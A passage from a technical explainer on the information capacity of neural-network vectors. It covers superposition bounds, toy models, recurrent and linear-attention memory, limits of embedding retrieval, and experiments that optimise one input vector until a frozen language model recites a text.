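$$\langle b_i, h \rangle = z_i \langle b_i, a_i \rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle$$

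The first term is the wanted signal if $\langle b_i, a_i \rangle$ is close to 1. The sum is *interference*, the contribution of every other active feature that overlaps with the probe.

Suppose each feature's probe is the same as its direction, and every pair of directions overlaps by less than $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ features are active, so the interference stays below $\varepsilon$ even if every contribution has the same sign. The random-vector argument shows how wide the vector has to be for overlaps that small. With $\mu = \varepsilon/k$, the requirement becomes

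$$d > \frac{4 k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of active features halves the permitted overlap, which requires four times the width. The required width still grows only logarithmically with $m$, so a linear reader can distinguish exponentially many features as long as few of them are active at once.

The harder part is to prove that no cleverer arrangement avoids the square. Garg and colleagues show that the width must be at least of order

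$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$$

The proof puts the overlap of every probe with every direction into an $m \times m$ table. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and because all the vectors have $d$ numbers, the table has at most $d$ linearly independent rows. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. So if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

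A single such pair causes little interference. But if every large group contains one, there must be many of them, and Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, gives a minimum number. Some probe must then overlap this strongly with at least $2k$ other features, and at least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. When a text activates those $k$ features together, the interference exceeds $\varepsilon$.

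This still applies if the probe ends with a bias and a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. These functions never reverse the order of two values, so if a threshold on the final output separates active from inactive features, some threshold on the raw weighted sum does too. In the example of two features in one number, ReLU improved the estimates of strength, but a threshold on the raw number would have identified a single active feature just as well.

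### Representation vectors and probe vectors

The vector that stores a feature (its representation vector) can differ from the vector that reads it (its probe). Suppose a two-number vector stores "mentions March" along (1, 0) and "is about a payment" along (0.8, 0.6). These directions overlap by 0.8, yet the probe (1, −4/3) reads the first feature perfectly, because its overlap with the first direction is 1 and with the second is 0. The probe (0, 5/3) does the same for the second feature. Representation vectors can therefore overlap with each other, as long as each feature's probe has little overlap with the other features' representation vectors.

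In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues add one long shared vector to every representation vector and a second long shared vector, almost perpendicular to the first, to every probe. All the representation vectors then point in nearly the same direction, and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, but the readings remain accurate. So a researcher can't tell how much the features interfere from the angles between representation vectors alone.

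This freedom can make the probes' readings noisier. Both probes in the two-number example have length 5/3, so they amplify random noise by two thirds. When Garg and colleagues limit the lengths of representation vectors and probes to about 1, and errors are small, each probe again points in almost the same direction as the feature it reads, and different features are nearly perpendicular.

### Fifty active features at width 4,096

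These formulas omit constants and cover the worst case, so putting a real model's width into them can mislead. For a million features at width 4,096, the random-vector argument guarantees overlaps below about 0.12. If the reader only has to tell whether a feature is present, an error of up to 0.5 is acceptable, so the guarantee covers just four active features. With fifty active, the same construction needs a width of about 550,000.

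A better construction might need less, but we can't calculate how much less from the lower bound because its constant is unspecified. For graded strengths, the bound is also uninformative here because, with these values of $m$ and $k$, it applies only if the permitted error is above 0.79. Garg and colleagues prove a separate version for yes-or-no features that covers this case.

Worst-case guarantees are demanding because they include the one set of active features whose contributions all push a reading the same way. In most sets, positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features in advance and then draws the directions at random. The required width now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. Without noise, the sufficient width is

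$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With an error of 0.5 and a one per cent chance of failure, width 4,096 is enough for 26 active features out of a million.

Even this is conservative. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical interference in a reading as about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.11 for fifty features. If the interference follows a bell curve, a reader with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly report about three of the million features as active. A higher threshold helps because far more features are inactive than active. At 0.6, a rough calculation gives one error, either a false report or a missed feature, in about thirty vectors. So a linear reader could recover nearly all of the 780 bits in the typical case, even though the worst-case guarantee stops at four features.

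The random model can overestimate interference between features that often occur together, because training can prevent it, and may underestimate interference in unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". He also shows that noise and interference share the same margin for error, so a vector with many active features tolerates less rounding or other disturbance.

These estimates depend heavily on whether features are sparse, and the figure of fifty active features is only an illustration. With 500 active features, the count in the table reaches about 6,200 bits, but the typical interference is 0.35, so a linear reader with a threshold of 0.5 would mark about 76,000 inactive features as active. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features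 is sparse.

Non-linear readers could handle more active features at once. Matching pursuit, for example, finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts it and looks for the next, so each feature it identifies stops interfering with the rest. Once it has found fifty active features, it can work out their strengths from 4,096 numbers. Vompa notes that transformers can, in principle, do this kind of step-by-step decoding. Standard sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use to find features, in effect read linearly, so a model could use features that these tools can't recover.

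Linear storage is an assumption too, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models follow curves or occupy several dimensions. Other codes could be far more compact. Identifying fifty features out of a million by number would take 20 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total, which would fit in 63 bfloat16 numbers. But a single wrong bit could turn "March" into an unrelated feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes the readings only slightly. Vompa argues that such abrupt changes make these codes very hard for neural networks to learn, because the networks train by gradual adjustment.

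### Computing new features

A model also has to compute new features from those it has stored. Even the 14,336 numbers inside a feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B are too few for each of a million features to have its own, let alone each combination of features.

Hänni and colleagues studied networks that take a set of yes-or-no features and determine, for every pair, whether both are active. The obvious method uses one neuron, a single unit of the network, for each pair. The neuron adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. A thousand features would need 499,500 of these neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are active. To check whether "March" and "payment" are both active, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other active features also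 activate some of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active.

The number of neurons this needs for $m$ features grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ when the input features are themselves in superposition. It grows more slowly, as the eighth power of $\log m$, when each input feature has its own entry in the input vector. Shi and colleagues calculate that this eighth power is about 25 billion for a million features, so the result describes how the requirement grows and isn't a practical design.

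Errors also accumulate if one layer's approximate output becomes the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that clean up the encoding of each yes-or-no value. They argue that a network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ through many layers, for nearly all sparse inputs, though Shi and colleagues describe the proof as a sketch. The method requires readings close to 0 or 1. If the readings for "active" and "inactive" are barely separable, the next layer may be unable to compute an AND of two features.

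Adler and Shavit find a limit by counting weights. If a network design can produce any list of $m'$ such ANDs in any order, each order needs its own setting of the weights. There are $m'!$ orders, so the weights must hold about $m' \log_2 m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, the network can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ new features. For $n = 4{,}096$ this is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants, compared with the $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions available for storage at an overlap of 0.2. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that training is likely to favour packing computation into as few neurons as possible.

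The limit applies to a design that can perform every task in the family, and one fixed task may need a much smaller network. Adler and Shavit also built a network whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the limit and that makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies its size by a factor that includes $2^k$, which is about $10^{15}$ when $k = 50$.

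Researchers disagree somewhat about why this near-quadratic capacity exceeds the $d^{1.5}$ of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher figure to thresholding after each stage, which removes small errors completely. Shi and colleagues think exact readings can't be the whole explanation, because any approximate reading with an error below one half becomes exact after a threshold. They point to differences in the tasks, the inputs covered and the resources counted. Their explanation seems safer, since the two results don't measure the same thing.

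More recent work by Li and colleagues supplies some of the missing constants. They calculate how wide a vector of randomly directed features must be for a single layer to read the AND of every pair from it, with a separate output unit for each pair. For a million features with fifty active, the leading terms of their formulas give widths between about 9,300 and 14,200, depending on the threshold and on what counts as success. The same method gives a width of about 3,200 for reading the fifty features themselves. The definition of success matters because unusually large interference with one feature can cause errors in every pair that includes it, so a network may be right on almost every input and still have a high average number of errors.

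Such ANDs can be readable even if they serve no purpose. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear reader recover all pairwise ANDs of sparse inputs. A probe that finds "March and payment" in a hidden vector may therefore be detecting only a by-product of how the layer mixes its inputs. Designed networks don't show what training produces either. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which sends inputs along overlapping channels assigned to particular outputs, later turned up in small trained networks. The follow-up that found it, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), doesn't yet extend the method to large networks.

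## Small networks trained on a known amount of information

The capacity estimates so far depend on an assumed noise level and number of active features. With a small network, researchers can instead use random data whose entropy they can calculate. They make the network pass the data through a vector or some other state of known size, and increase the amount of data until the network stops reproducing it. To return forty random letters, for example, a network must carry 188 bits in its state.

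A network can fail this test because its state is too small for the data, because training failed to find an encoding that would fit, or because the state holds the information in a form that the next part of the network can't decode. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the conclusions depend on the experiment's controls.

### Twenty features in five numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze many features into a short vector and then recover them. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network adds up the directions $a_i$ of the active features to get the vector $h$, then reads each feature with that feature's own direction:

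$$\hat{z}_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\langle a_i, h \rangle + b_i\right)$$

Training adjusts the directions and the biases $b_i$ to minimise the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

A network that had to represent twenty features in a vector of five numbers kept only the five most important when the features were always active. It kept more when the features were sparser. A smaller network, with five features and two numbers, kept only two features when they were always active. It kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, when each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was zero 90 per cent of the time.

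This follows from a trade-off in the training loss. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|a_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j \langle a_i, a_j \rangle^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap. For this linear reader, storing more features than there are numbers never pays. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing when only one feature is active, as in the example of two features sharing one number, and a negative bias can remove small positive ones too. Dense features lose this advantage.

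Elhage and colleagues checked whether training had found the best code in that two-feature case, which is small enough to solve by hand. The number can store the first feature, the second, or both in opposite directions, and they calculated the exact loss for each option. The trained networks switched abruptly between the options, much as they had predicted. At least in this case, poor training doesn't explain why a network drops a feature.

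Lack of storage doesn't explain it either. At 90 per cent sparsity, it takes only 2.3 bits on average to specify which of five features are active, and two 16-bit numbers can hold 32 bits. However, the strengths of the active features are real numbers, so the complete input has no finite entropy. The experiment measures capacity in features rather than bits.

In a network with 400 equally important features and a vector of 30 numbers, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the vector's length doubles the number of features learned. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with length, but a vector can use that many only if few features are active at once. If every feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, storing twice as many features also means twice as many active ones, so the vector must be twice as long to keep the interference the same. *Emergent phases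 of superposition* (2026) uses the same network to distinguish full representation, in which every feature has a direction, from partial representation, in which the stored features overlap but others have directions of almost zero length. A vector can therefore show superposition without representing everything in the data.

### One number per hidden unit

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which update a single state vector as they read a text one step at a time. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) tested whether such networks could reproduce 64 random numbers some steps after receiving them. Networks with fewer than 64 hidden units (the numbers in the state vector) made errors, while those with more reproduced the input almost perfectly. The error followed the same curve in every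 type of recurrent network they tested.

To rule out bad training, they had an automatic tuner try hundreds to thousands of training settings for each type of network and each task, using what they describe as CPU-millennia of computation. After that much tuning, it's unlikely that every design failed at the same point by accident.

In principle, Shannon's trick of alternating the digits of two numbers would let a state of 32 numbers store 64. But that code is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an input can alter many digits of the stored number. The networks compute continuous functions, and no continuous code can fit 64 independent numbers into 63 without giving some different inputs the same state. The limit of one number per unit therefore comes from the kind of code a network can use, not from how much the state can store. This limit also can't be converted into bits without knowing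 how precisely each number was recovered.

### Copying from a fixed state

State-space models, such as Mamba, also compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps something from every earlier token. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on what a fixed state can copy. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$, and then has to repeat it. Everything it writes depends on its state at the end of the string. If the state has $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible values, the model can produce at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different outputs, but there are $D^L$ equally likely strings. Its chance of copying a string correctly is therefore at most

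$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

A string of 300 random letters contains 1,410 bits. A model with a 1,400-bit state would copy fewer than one such string in a thousand, however well it was trained.

Most practical models are far below this limit. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so they also tested what models learn. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer, while the best transformer remained nearly perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

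Another of their tasks separates memory from the ability to search. The model sees a random string and a short sequence from it, and has to give the letters that follow that sequence in the string. When the sequence comes after the string, the model must remember the whole string, and the state-space models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence comes first, the model can discard everything that doesn't match, and the same kinds of model handled longer strings perfectly. Since they could find the match, their difficulty was in remembering the string.

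The gap also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Given a phone book of 70 or more random entries and asked for one number, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain only about 2,300 bits. Jelassi and colleagues ran a similar test of copying passages, and point out that the large Mamba models had states with enough bits to hold the text. They argue that the transformer did better because its design makes copying easier to learn. But they didn't train the pretrained Mamba models further on copying, so these tests can't show how much the states could have held with that training.

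### Thirty-two pairs in 1,024 numbers

More recent work has tested this directly, mostly on *linear attention*. A linear attention layer turns each token into two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and adds their product to a matrix. To retrieve a value, it multiplies the matrix by a query $q$:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad M_t^\top q = \sum_{i \le t} \langle q, k_i \rangle \, v_i$$

If the query matches one key, the matrix returns that key's value plus a little of every value whose key overlaps with the query. The same interference affects a linear probe. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that an overloaded matrix therefore gets gradually worse instead of losing whole entries, and argues that only a larger matrix can raise the limit.

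Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured that limit in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* by giving small networks random key-value pairs and asking for the values. A state of 1,024 numbers could return about 32 pairs. Quadrupling the state quadrupled the number of pairs, so the capacity was about one pair for every 32 numbers. To check that the state was responsible, they kept its size fixed and varied the network from 0.27 million to 4.4 million parameters. Most of the networks still recalled about the same number of pairs.

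Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so 32 pairs amount to 384 bits. That is 0.375 bits per number in the state, or 2.3 per cent of the nominal capacity if each number has 16 bits. With a vocabulary four times as large, each pair took up 36 numbers in the state. If half of that vocabulary was again values, each pair carried 14 bits, or 0.39 bits per number. The number of pairs the state can hold therefore depends on the vocabulary, but the bits stored per number hardly change. All these networks read their state with a single multiplication, so the low figure may be due more to this way of reading than to how much the state can store.

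The same ratio predicted that one layer of their language models, which have about 340 million parameters, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. When trained only to recall pairs, a layer of that size recalled 3,442 out of 4,096. Ordinary language training doesn't produce comparable recall. A transformer of similar size learned to copy from its context, but a linear attention model didn't do so reliably until Lindqvist and Orvieto trained it on copying. Only about 1.7 per cent of the tokens in their text sample completed a rare word pair from earlier in the passage, so ordinary text does little to train recall. Repeating sentences and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context improved recall without enlarging the state.

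How much a model recalls also depends on the prompt. Researchers tested models on trivia questions, each accompanied by a text in which they had replaced the answer. One linear attention model gave the new answer 14.4 per cent of the time, and the transformer did so 16.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead prompted the models with the four words that came just before the answer in the text, these figures rose to 60.3 and 73.8 per cent. A test using only the original questions would have underestimated what both models could retrieve and missed most of the difference between them.

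*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a preliminary study that has not been peer reviewed, reports a more extreme training failure. Its networks also had a state of 1,024 numbers, and the best recalled nearly all of 32 pairs, about 150 bits of random values. In another test, the network had to remember only four pairs, or 23 bits, while reading a stretch of irrelevant tokens. Its accuracy was 2.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, the same architecture reached 100 per cent. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with varied distances, compared with one of ten without.

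Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests also show that comparisons of architectures can easily mislead. Adding a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it but adds nothing to the recurrent state, raised one network's accuracy on 32 pairs from 52 to 98 per cent. Without the convolution, a better learning rate alone raised it to 87 per cent. Differences between studies may have similar causes. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), accuracy again rises with the size of the state, but the simplest form of linear attention works only with the smallest number of pairs, whereas it was one of the two best in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests.

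### All the pairs of 46 documents

Many search engines represent each document and each query as a single vector, then rank the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is their overlap. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many documents this method can handle if any pair of them might be the right answer to a query.

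They first removed language from the problem. In their *free-embedding* experiment there are no texts, only vectors of length 1, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers in them directly. Each pair of documents has its own query, which must rank those two above all the others. The researchers added documents one at a time until the optimisation could no longer get every query right. For vectors of $d$ numbers, the largest workable number of documents closely followed

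$$n \approx -10.53 + 4.031\,d + 0.0520\,d^2 + 0.0037\,d^3$$

Vectors of 12 numbers were enough for 46 documents, while 100 documents needed more than 18 numbers. Extrapolating the curve to vectors of 4,096 numbers gives 250 million documents, but that is far beyond the small vectors used in the experiments.

Forty-six documents form 1,035 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 10 bits. Twelve 16-bit numbers can nominally hold 192 bits, but the extra capacity is of little use because the reader can only compare dot products and can't look up a pair by its number. The same 46 document vectors must also work for all 1,035 queries. Each query must rank two documents above the other 44, so the vectors must satisfy 91,080 inequalities at once.

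Surprisingly, four numbers would be enough if the arithmetic were exact. In a standard construction from geometry, each document gets an angle $\theta$ and the vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$. For documents at angles $s$ and $t$, there is a query whose dot product with every document is a constant minus

$$\left(1 - \cos(\theta - s)\right)\left(1 - \cos(\theta - t)\right)$$

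This product is zero for the two wanted documents and positive for all others, so the wanted ones come first however many documents there are. But the scores get very close. With 46 evenly spaced documents and vectors scaled to length 1, a wrong document that lies between two right ones scores only about 0.00003 lower. Neighboring bfloat16 values near these scores differ by more than a hundred times that amount.

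A dot-product reader therefore runs out of usable differences in score long before it runs out of bits. Weller and colleagues prove a limit that takes this into account. Suppose every right document must outscore every wrong one by at least $2\gamma$. Queries for different sets of $k$ documents must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. Counting how many balls fit, as in Shannon's argument, gives

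$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \le d \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$, each number in the vector contributes at most 3.5 bits. Retrieving every set of 1,000 documents out of a million would then take at least 3,296 numbers. For pairs from 46 documents, the bound is only three numbers, so the twelve numbers in the experiment also reflect what gradient descent can find. Weller and colleagues argue that no real embedding model can succeed where free embeddings fail. The four-number code shows that this is too strong as a mathematical claim, although a model that must tolerate rounding could hardly use such a code.

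They then turned the problem into a dataset called LIMIT. Each document lists fewer than 50 things that a person likes, from a list of 1,850, and each query asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two right documents, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all pairs of 46 documents. In the full version, which adds almost 50,000 other documents, leading embedding models with vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers struggled to put even 20 per cent of the right documents in their top 100. With only the 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60 per cent of the right documents in its top two.

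Too few dimensions can't explain these scores on the small version, since twelve are enough, and probably don't explain them on the full version either. If each of the 1,850 things had a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference from a document with fifty of them would be about 0.11, against a signal of 1. By that rough estimate, dot products would almost always rank the right two documents first. The embedding models hadn't learned such a code, and extra training on similar examples raised the share of right documents that ranked in the top ten only from near zero to at most 2.8 per cent.

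The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents, so the task is easy for a model that can read the query and the documents together. This result doesn't show whether the embedding models' vectors contain the missing facts in some other form, because Gemini read the original texts, not the vectors.

### Bits in the weights

The same method can measure how much a network stores in its weights. The random data then has to stay the same throughout training, so that the network can memorise it. Collins and colleagues trained recurrent networks to give random yes-or-no answers to random inputs. A network that gets a fraction $p$ of $b$ answers right has stored

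$$b\left(1 + p \log_2 p + (1 - p)\log_2(1 - p)\right)$$

bits about them. If it gets 90 per cent of 10,000 answers right, that is about 5,300 bits. When they chose the number of answers to make this total as large as possible, the networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average. The simplest recurrent networks stored slightly more than more elaborate designs but were much harder to train on difficult tasks, so the elaborate designs probably owed their success to easier training, not greater capacity.

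Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to small transformers in *How much do language models memorize?*. Each training sequence had 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's predictions, and counted the reduction from 704 as memorised information. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, since better training might have stored more. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added storage went unused.

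The 3.6 bits are an average over weights that together stored a whole dataset during a million training steps. They don't measure how much a hidden vector computed for one text can hold, so multiplying 3.6 bits by the vector's 4,096 numbers, which gives about 14,700 bits, doesn't give the vector's capacity.

One of Morris and colleagues' models had 1.06 million parameters and memorised about 3.75 million bits, equivalent to some 5,300 complete sequences. Each of its hidden vectors had 128 numbers and a nominal capacity of 2,048 bits. For the model to continue a memorised sequence, the vector needs to hold only about 18 bits, 12 to identify the sequence and 6 to give the position in it. The rest of the information comes from the weights, as in the example of the memorised poem.

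Performance doesn't show a link between the two capacities either. When Collins and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict Wikipedia text, networks with the same number of parameters did about equally well, even though some had many more hidden units than others.

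## Optimising one vector until a frozen model recites a text

Training a small network on random data shows how much that network can learn to store. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B from scratch for every test would be far too expensive, so researchers can instead keep the trained model fixed and optimise a vector that goes into it. If some setting of the vector's 4,096 numbers makes the model recite a chosen text, a vector of that size can carry at least enough information to identify that text.

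### Training the vector and freezing the model

Kuratov and colleagues ran this experiment on fourteen models. They put a vector of random numbers in front of a text, where the model would normally have the embedding of a token. The model processes the vector and the text together, and gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the vector $e$ and the tokens before it. The total cross-entropy of a text of $n$ tokens is then

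$$\mathcal{L}(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An optimiser works out how a small change in each number of $e$ would affect this total, and adjusts the numbers to lower it. It repeats this step until the model's most probable token is the right one at every position, or until it has taken 5,000 steps. The model's weights never change. The result is a *crammed vector*, which works for one text and one model. For the next text, the optimiser starts again from random numbers. For long texts and the larger models, 5,000 steps take 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre chip.

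During this process the model always receives the true earlier tokens, which is called *teacher forcing*. In the invoice sentence, it predicts "March" after the true "14", even if it had predicted "12" there, so a mistake can't affect later positions. Kuratov and colleagues count a text as reconstructed if the model's top prediction is right for more than 99 per cent of the tokens under teacher forcing. For a text of 1,568 tokens, that allows up to 15 mistakes.

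The model can recover the text from the vector one token at a time, because every later position can attend to the vector and the tokens so far show how far the recitation has got. Each step needs only the information that distinguishes the next token from its alternatives.

### Books, fan fiction and random words

Kuratov and colleagues tested passages from PG-19, a collection of old books. They also tested fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late for the models to have trained on it, and sequences of words picked at random from a list of 100,000. For the books and fan fiction, they used a fixed series of lengths between 64 and 3,072 tokens, with 50 texts for each length.

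Besides the longest reconstructed text, they report two averages. *Tokens gained* is the number of tokens that the model predicts correctly with the vector, minus the number that it predicts correctly without it. *Information gain* is the fall in the text's total cross-entropy:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}$$

If the model gives "March" a probability of one eighth without the vector and almost 1 with it, that token adds nearly three bits to the gain. A token that already has a probability close to 1 without the vector adds almost nothing.

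| Model and width | Text | Longest text (tokens) | Tokens gained | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 768 | Books | 80 | 71 | 396 |
| | Fan fiction | 80 | 71 | 378 |
| | Random words | 65 | 61 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2,048 | Books | 512 | 426 | 2,120 |
| | Fan fiction | 512 | 450 | 2,214 |
| | Random words | 316 | 295 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 | Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
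| | Fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| | Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain these results. The Pythia models' training data includes PG-19, yet they did no better on it than on the new fan fiction. The random words are stronger evidence, because their order was chosen after training and so can't be stored in the weights, even if the spelling of every word is.

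### A budget in bits

Llama-3.1-8B can recite twice as many tokens from a book as from a list of random words, but the information gain differs by only 7 per cent, which is less than the variation between individual texts. The vector seems to provide a fixed number of bits, and each token of a book needs fewer of them because the model can predict much of the text without the vector. For the Pythia models, however, the gain was clearly higher on random words.

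Kuratov and colleagues found the same limit in texts too long to fit in the vector. The optimisation lowered the total cross-entropy of these texts by roughly the same amount, whatever their length. For Llama-3.2-1B, that amount is about 2,100 bits. At three bits per token, a 600-token text would need 1,800 bits and fit, while a 1,000-token text would need 3,000 bits, and about 900 bits of cross-entropy would remain after the optimisation.

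Tokens also take more optimisation steps when the frozen model assigns them a lower probability. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) trained vectors on texts that grew by one token at a time, and counted the steps each new token took. The rank correlation between a token's improbability and its step count was 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.44 and 0.56 for three other models, and it was positive in all 50 texts for each model. A token's position in the text didn't explain the relationship.

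Giving the model up to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text before the part it had to recite made little difference. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, recited about 360 tokens after this text, compared with 335 without it.

### Twenty-eight per cent or seven

Kuratov and colleagues measure how well a model uses its input vector by dividing the tokens gained by the largest number of tokens the vector has room for. For Llama-3.1-8B and books, that is

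$$\frac{1{,}094}{65{,}536 / 16.97} = \frac{1{,}094}{3{,}862} \approx 28\%$$

In bits, the same result is

$$\frac{4{,}866}{65{,}536} \approx 7\%$$

The first percentage is about four times the second because the first calculation counts every token as 17 bits, the maximum. The tokens in a book carry far less information, because the earlier text makes most of them easy to predict. Here, 4,866 bits divided by 1,094 tokens is 4.4 bits for each token gained, about a quarter of the maximum.

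The percentage in tokens also depends on what the model recites. On random words it falls to 16 per cent, while the percentage in bits stays at 7 per cent. The percentage in bits is better for questions about the vector. By that measure, Llama-3.2-1B uses 6.5 per cent of its nominal capacity and Pythia-160M about 3 per cent.

All these percentages assume 16 bits per number. Kuratov and colleagues describe the Llama-3.1-8B vector as bfloat16 but don't state its precision during optimisation. If it was 32-bit, the vector's nominal capacity was 131,072 bits and the model used less than 4 per cent of it.

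The 4,866 bits come to 1.2 bits per number in the vector, about three times the 0.375 that Lindqvist and Orvieto found in the state of small linear attention networks. By Shannon's formula, a vector has this capacity when the signal is about four times as strong as the noise. Nothing in the experiment adds noise of that strength, so the limit must come from how the model reads the vector or how well the optimiser searches.

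The optimiser certainly accounts for part of the shortfall. In one variant, Tarasov and colleagues write the vector as $e = Wz + b$, where $z$ has only 256 numbers, and train $W$, $z$ and $b$ together for each text. Since $b$ can be any vector, this changes only the path the optimiser takes, not the vectors it can reach. Yet it raised SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957, and from 1,208 bits to 3,271. In another variant, they penalise vectors that push the model's hidden vectors in its first four layers away from their usual directions. This raised Llama-3.1-8B to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits, or 8.6 per cent of nominal capacity. The published figures are therefore lower bounds on what one vector can make these models emit, and a better search may raise them.

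Information gain can also overstate the number of bits in a vector when the model predicts badly without it. Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the trained layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones and could still make it recite 148 tokens, with an information gain of 4,396 bits. That is 30 bits per token, enough to choose from a vocabulary of 800 million. Most of this gain came from correcting confidently wrong predictions, which lowers the cross-entropy by more bits than are needed to identify the right token. Random words may cause a smaller overestimate, because a vector can lower the cross-entropy just by making the model expect a list of random words.

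The gain can also be too low, because a recitation only needs the right token to be the most probable one, even if its probability is modest. When Tarasov and colleagues changed the loss so that it rewarded high probabilities less, Llama-3.1-8B recited 1,557 tokens instead of 1,424, but its information gain fell from 4,644 bits to 2,141. Neither error is likely to be large when an undamaged model recites ordinary prose and the vector is optimised with the standard loss.

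In ordinary use, the vector at that position is the embedding of a single token and carries at most 17 bits. The optimised vector carries almost 300 times as much because an optimiser spent thousands of steps fitting it to one text, which it had in full. A language model computes its own hidden vectors in a single pass through its layers, and it isn't trained to pack information into them this tightly.

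### Sixteen vectors, or two vectors and one pass

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of trained vectors. Kuratov and colleagues got Pythia-160M to reconstruct 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, nearly filling the model's 2,048-token context window. Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, slightly fewer than the 512 it reconstructed from one vector. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test anything near that length.

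This is an inefficient way to store text. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 kilobytes, more than the 1,568 tokens do as plain text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, shrinks the same books to less than a sixth of their original size when it uses Pythia-160M's predictions.

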